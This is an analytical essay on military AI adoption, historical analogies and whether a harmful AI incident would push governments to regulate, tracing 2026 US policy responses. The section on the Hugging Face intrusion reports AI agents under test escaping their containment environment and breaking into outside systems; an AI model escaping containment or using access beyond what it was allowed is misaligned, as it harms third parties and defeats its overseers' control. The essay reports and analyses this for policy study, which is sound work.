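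Aircraft carriers had no private customers, so the Navy could decide exactly what it was buying. AI companies, by contrast, sell mainly to civilians and can set conditions. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

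This dispute nearly reverses the roles in the Mitchell story, because the military wanted to use the technology more freely and its maker objected. Michael argued that a private company should not set the military's rules. Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon won the immediate fight, because its agreements with other firms appear to give it more control. But they see the dispute as a sign of how much influence technology companies now have over war.

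The episode also shows that software can be easier to install than to remove. In March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's technology removed from military operations within six months. At the time, Claude was the only large AI model running on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News. In late October Toh and Mullins still could not tell whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They say the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but some of the reports they cite for this date from March.

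Software can be deployed much faster than ships can be built. The *Essex* took 38 months to get from order to first combat, while GenAI.mil gained more than a million users in five months. A country that fell behind in AI software could therefore catch up more quickly than a navy without carriers could have in 1941. This is less true of drones, which need factories and parts, and of anything that depends on years of collected data.

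AI's failures are also harder to find in trials. Observers at the bombing of the *Ostfriesland* could count the hits and watch the ship sink, but a wrong answer from a chatbot can look exactly like a right one. Fixing one fault in an AI system may also create another. When researchers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, the cars learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

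An enemy will also try to make the system fail, so a tool that passes every peacetime trial may do badly against people who have studied it. In one test, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training its soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

This difference is one of degree. The trials of the 1920s and 1930s also failed to reveal important things, such as how badly several carriers would work together in battle, but admirals could at least see when an aircraft missed its target.

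Rivals can also watch and imitate one another more easily now. Navies spied on one another's carriers between the wars, but building a copy took years. Today the main tools are commercial products. Russian and Ukrainian drones have used the same line of American Nvidia processors, which Russia gets through the grey market.

Governments also have less control over what outsiders can observe. Jing'an, a Chinese company, claims to have used ship and flight data to follow more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft in early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company was advertising its abilities, and American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate the stealthiest US communications. Still, if rivals can see how American forces fight with AI, they can learn from it without first being attacked, as the United States learned about small drones from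 Ukraine.

### The electricity analogy

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) think AI has more in common with electricity than with the aircraft carrier. They call AI and electricity general-purpose technologies, an economics term for technologies that keep improving, have many different uses across many industries, and deliver most of their benefits only when other technologies change to suit them. They think AI plausibly fits this description but the aircraft engine does not, because its range of uses is limited.

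Factories show why the benefits take time. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came later, when owners replaced the shafts and belts with a separate motor for each machine.

Electricity spread through armed forces in a similar way. Over many decades, it went into searchlights, radio, submarine engines and the systems that aimed guns. It also made industry more productive, so a country could build more weapons of every kind. Ding and Dafoe think scholars have overlooked this type of change, and note that a review of 60 cases of military innovation did not mention electricity.

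They also argue that the country with the strongest civilian industry gains most from a general-purpose technology, even if another country uses it in war first. Other scholars had suggested that such technologies would spread quickly and help weaker powers catch up. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and little electrical industry compared with Britain. Its production of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

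The two analogies lead to different expectations about AI:

| | If AI is like the carrier | If AI is like electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Where the effects appear | In one kind of warfare | Across all the services, and in industry |
| How long it takes | About twenty years, then a rapid change in war | Several decades, with no single turning point |
| Who gains most | The military with the best doctrine and officers | The country with the most engineers and the strongest AI industry |
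| What an attack could do | Speed up orders and settle arguments about use | Free up money and authority, but not create an industry |

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports comparing military AI to electricity. AI is turning up in targeting, translation, paperwork and drones at the same time, and private firms supply it. Much of what people do on GenAI.mil resembles the first electric factories, where a new motor drove the old belts. It speeds up tasks such as writing reports to Congress without changing how the department works.

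Maven is harder to fit into Ding and Dafoe's argument. In less than ten years, it increased the number of targets the military could process at least fiftyfold, a large change in one part of warfare. Ding and Dafoe could reply that speeding up one task is not a transformation, and Steckler says that AI has not changed the nature of how America fights.

That reply also exposes a weakness in their theory. If the benefits of AI may take decades to appear, poor results today are not evidence for or against the theory. Their timetable may also be too slow, because electricity needed power stations and wiring, while AI can run on computers and networks the military already has. They also base the timetable mainly on one technology, and the next one could easily behave differently.

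### What the history of 1941 can tell the Pentagon

Hegseth has ordered the whole department to use AI, and half the staff have tried it, so the charge that leaders are rejecting a weapon that works doesn't apply to American AI in 2026. A more reasonable criticism is that the Pentagon has neglected organisation, because it has bought AI faster than it has trained people to check the answers. Buying the technology was also the easier part with the Army's radar in Hawaii.

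The Pentagon may also be neglecting its defences against AI. An opponent that can feed false data to American systems, or hide from them, would benefit from the Pentagon's dependence on AI. Buying more AI would not fix this weakness and could make it worse.

Faster adoption is also not always safer. Kuo's warning about reformers who rush testing and dismiss reasonable objections closely fits the period before the ship incident. Steckler wants the military to move faster, but still thinks it should modernise testing and oversight rather than abolish them. He argues that soldiers won't use tools they don't trust, so careful testing may eventually speed up adoption.

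Daniels's lesson about realistic exercises still applies, and it matters more with AI because AI's failures are harder to see. An exercise that assumes the software works will teach very little. A better one would feed the software false information and measure how long people take to notice. The Navy's path to promotion for aviators is also worth copying. Steckler says officers still advance by avoiding failure, which discourages them from experimenting or admitting that a new tool doesn't work.

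The lesson about lead time also applies to military AI, but to different things. To have the ships it needed in 1941, the Navy had to order them years before the attack. Software is quick to copy, so a government could probably give every unit a better AI model within months of an attack, but it could not produce labelled data, experienced targeting officers or a non-Chinese supply of drone parts in that time.

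## Would a harmful AI incident force governments to act?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control expect governments to ignore the danger until AI causes a visible disaster, which they call a "warning shot", and then to regulate it quickly. This would be similar to the way militaries adopted neglected weapons after an attack.

### Who expects a warning shot to work

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a harmful AI incident would make governments more likely to act. Governments find it hard to justify regulating an abstract risk in advance, so a pause in development or compulsory oversight looks politically impossible. After an incident, advocates could ask politicians to respond to a failure they had seen, which is easier than asking them to imagine one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that many people are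 waiting for more evidence, partly because AI has done much less harm so far than its critics forecast.

Incidents have changed AI policy on a small scale. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) cites a British algorithm for sorting visa applications, a law on AI in job interviews and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. These remedies were narrow, and none required a powerful industry to stop developing its main product.

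Some of the people most worried about AI think it is wrong to expect a harmful incident to force governments to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first. Any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system, so it probably wouldn't implicate the dangerous kind. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to the hope that disasters will bring safety advocates easy support, and says that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone". A commenter on that post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, on COVID-19. Yudkowsky believes the pandemic was a man-made disaster, which is disputed, and says that about half of the United States responded by turning against vaccines.

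*Warning shots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful and suggests that governments may act without a disaster. It argues that politicians could wait for most earlier disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk. If they realise that AI threatens them personally, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one, although their first response was to build the bomb.

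### Restraint or armament?

Pearl Harbor is a poor model for the warning-shot argument for much the same reason. The attack came from an identifiable enemy, and the obvious response was to build more aircraft and ships, which the United States was already doing. Under the warning-shot argument, a government would respond to harm by restraining its own companies, possibly while foreign rivals carry on. None of the attacks covered so far made the victim give up the weapon. Britain responded to the Gotha raids by creating an air force that could bomb Germany, and the US Navy responded to the sinking of the *Eilat* by developing its own missile.

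The government's response would therefore depend heavily on who caused the incident. If a foreign government used AI to shut down American power stations, the Pentagon, which is already buying AI quickly, would have a strong argument for buying more. If the cause were an accident at an American company, restraint would be easier to argue for because there would be no enemy to arm against. Even so, some of the ideas now before Congress involve using more AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists proposals for government and industry to deploy defensive AI against hackers.

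A scandal in autumn 2026 showed how much faster the US government can act against a rival. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US officials suspected a woman close to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department closed a loophole in its chip export rules on 16 November, and the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The chip bills already existed, and attaching them to a bill that Congress passes every year is easier than passing a new law, so having a foreign rival was not the only thing that helped.

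### What an event needs in order to change the law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how issues reach the top of the government's agenda. He separated the problems people are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have ready, and the political situation, including who holds office. These three usually develop independently. A new law becomes possible when someone brings all three together during what Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or an election can open a window. It may close because attention moves on, nobody has a workable proposal, or people feel they have already dealt with the problem.

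Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies disasters, which he calls focusing events. They are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, or a sign of greater harm to come. They hurt a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of them at the same time. Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the amount of damage did not determine what Congress did. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation. Hurricanes were also very destructive, but no comparable group pressed for action after them.

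The oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in March 1989 met Birkland's and Kingdon's conditions well. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, so draft laws and experienced lobbyists were already available. It passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the spill.

The Navy's carrier program was even further along in December 1941. Congress had authorized the ships in 1940 and the Navy had ordered eleven, so nobody had to draft a proposal or win a vote after the attack. The equivalent for AI would be a federal safety law in force, with a funded agency to carry it out. In July 2026 the United States had only bills and draft voluntary standards.

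### The Hugging Face intrusion

That month OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. The agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test.

The intrusion fits most of Birkland's definition because it was sudden, new and a plausible sign of worse to come. But its known victims were technology companies, so it is a weak test of how governments would respond to a disaster with many deaths. The public learned who was responsible only when OpenAI announced it, five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in. A warning of this kind depends partly on companies' willingness to disclose it.

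The table lists the main events around the intrusion. Most of the dates come from *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) and the September and October editions.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduces the FRONTIER Act on AI safety. An executive order calls for voluntary standards for new models. |
| 14 July | The White House announces a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers. |
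| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduces a bill on testing models before release. |
| 23 July | A Democrat and a Republican introduce the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. |
| 9 September | California enacts two laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors. |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees. |
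| 16 September | A Republican senator blocks a kill-switch bill in the Senate. |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models. |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump. |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. |
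| 15 October | News breaks that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. |
| 16 October | Three federal bodies publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress. |

Other governments also responded. In September, twenty governments and the European Union adopted a call for control of the most advanced models, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026).

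### What the intrusion caused

The House kill-switch bill has one of the clearest links to the intrusion. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Baeza Garcia (2026) presents it as a response in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The ten voluntary practices of October are another likely result, because they address the same kind of failure. They advise developers to limit the tools and networks that agents can reach during tests.

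It is less clear that the incident prompted Warner's bill. He introduced it on the day OpenAI took responsibility, so he or his staff had almost certainly been working on it before they knew what had happened.

Much of the rest was already in progress. The FRONTIER Act was a month old. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In early 2025, California legislators had introduced both bills that became law on 9 September. The FTC's subpoenas cover recent incidents, but Axios reported in September that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion.

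The White House accord also continued an existing policy. On 1 July, before anyone outside knew of the break-in, the administration was reportedly in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier in September, so public pressure may well have affected the accord's timing and ceremony. The break-in does not seem to have changed his preference for letting companies police themselves.

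Several new events occurred in September, alongside the delayed effects of July. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed further incidents, with OpenAI's involving American and Australian government websites. OpenAI's pause came after those disclosures, more than two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people close to the negotiations over a bipartisan Senate bill said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill.

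A resignation harms nobody, so it does not fit Birkland's definition. The resignation may have had so much effect because the earlier incidents had made Coxon's warning easier to believe. The pressure on AI companies in 2026 seems to have grown from a series of events, much as the British Admiralty accepted convoys in 1917 after months of losses.

The pledges to slow down soon faced a legal challenge, a problem that rearmament does not have. Four customers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

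### Why Congress had not passed a safety law by December

In Kingdon's terms, the problem had Washington's attention. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. By 29 September the talks had stopped, and the Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, said he was "frustrated" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

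Congress had many proposals, but they conflicted. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to build a kill switch and control it themselves, while the House bill would let the government order a shutdown. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a plan from Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, to make companies pay for damage their agents do. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities). Members also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws.

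Kennedy tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software for analysing prescriptions, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). He offered a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected it as a further delay. A Republican objection also stopped Warner's bill, according to a 1 October report, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

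Kennedy said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably before the new Congress met in January.

The groups pressing for a law were also divided. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have met that test. Safety advocates attacked the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

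Incident reporting shows how long a proposal can go unadopted. Sixteen months before the intrusion, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommended that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, a rule modelled on those for nuclear power and other dangerous industries. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it now required companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to ASPI's *Ukraine’s drones hit three Yandex data centres* (2026), a news digest. But in December mandatory reporting was still one of several competing ideas in Congress.

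It is too early to conclude from this evidence that the warning-shot argument is wrong. By early December, less than five months had passed since the intrusion, whereas Congress took seventeen months to respond to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The election may also have created a new opportunity for government action. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined concerns about AI with concerns about data centres, and voters who approved more than forty local measures against data centres may have cared more about electricity and water than about rogue agents.

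Democrats will still need Republican help in the new Congress. They will have 56 of the 100 senators, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and too few members in either house to override a presidential veto. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is strengthening the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. That would give the House a tougher bill but could make Republican votes in the Senate harder to win.
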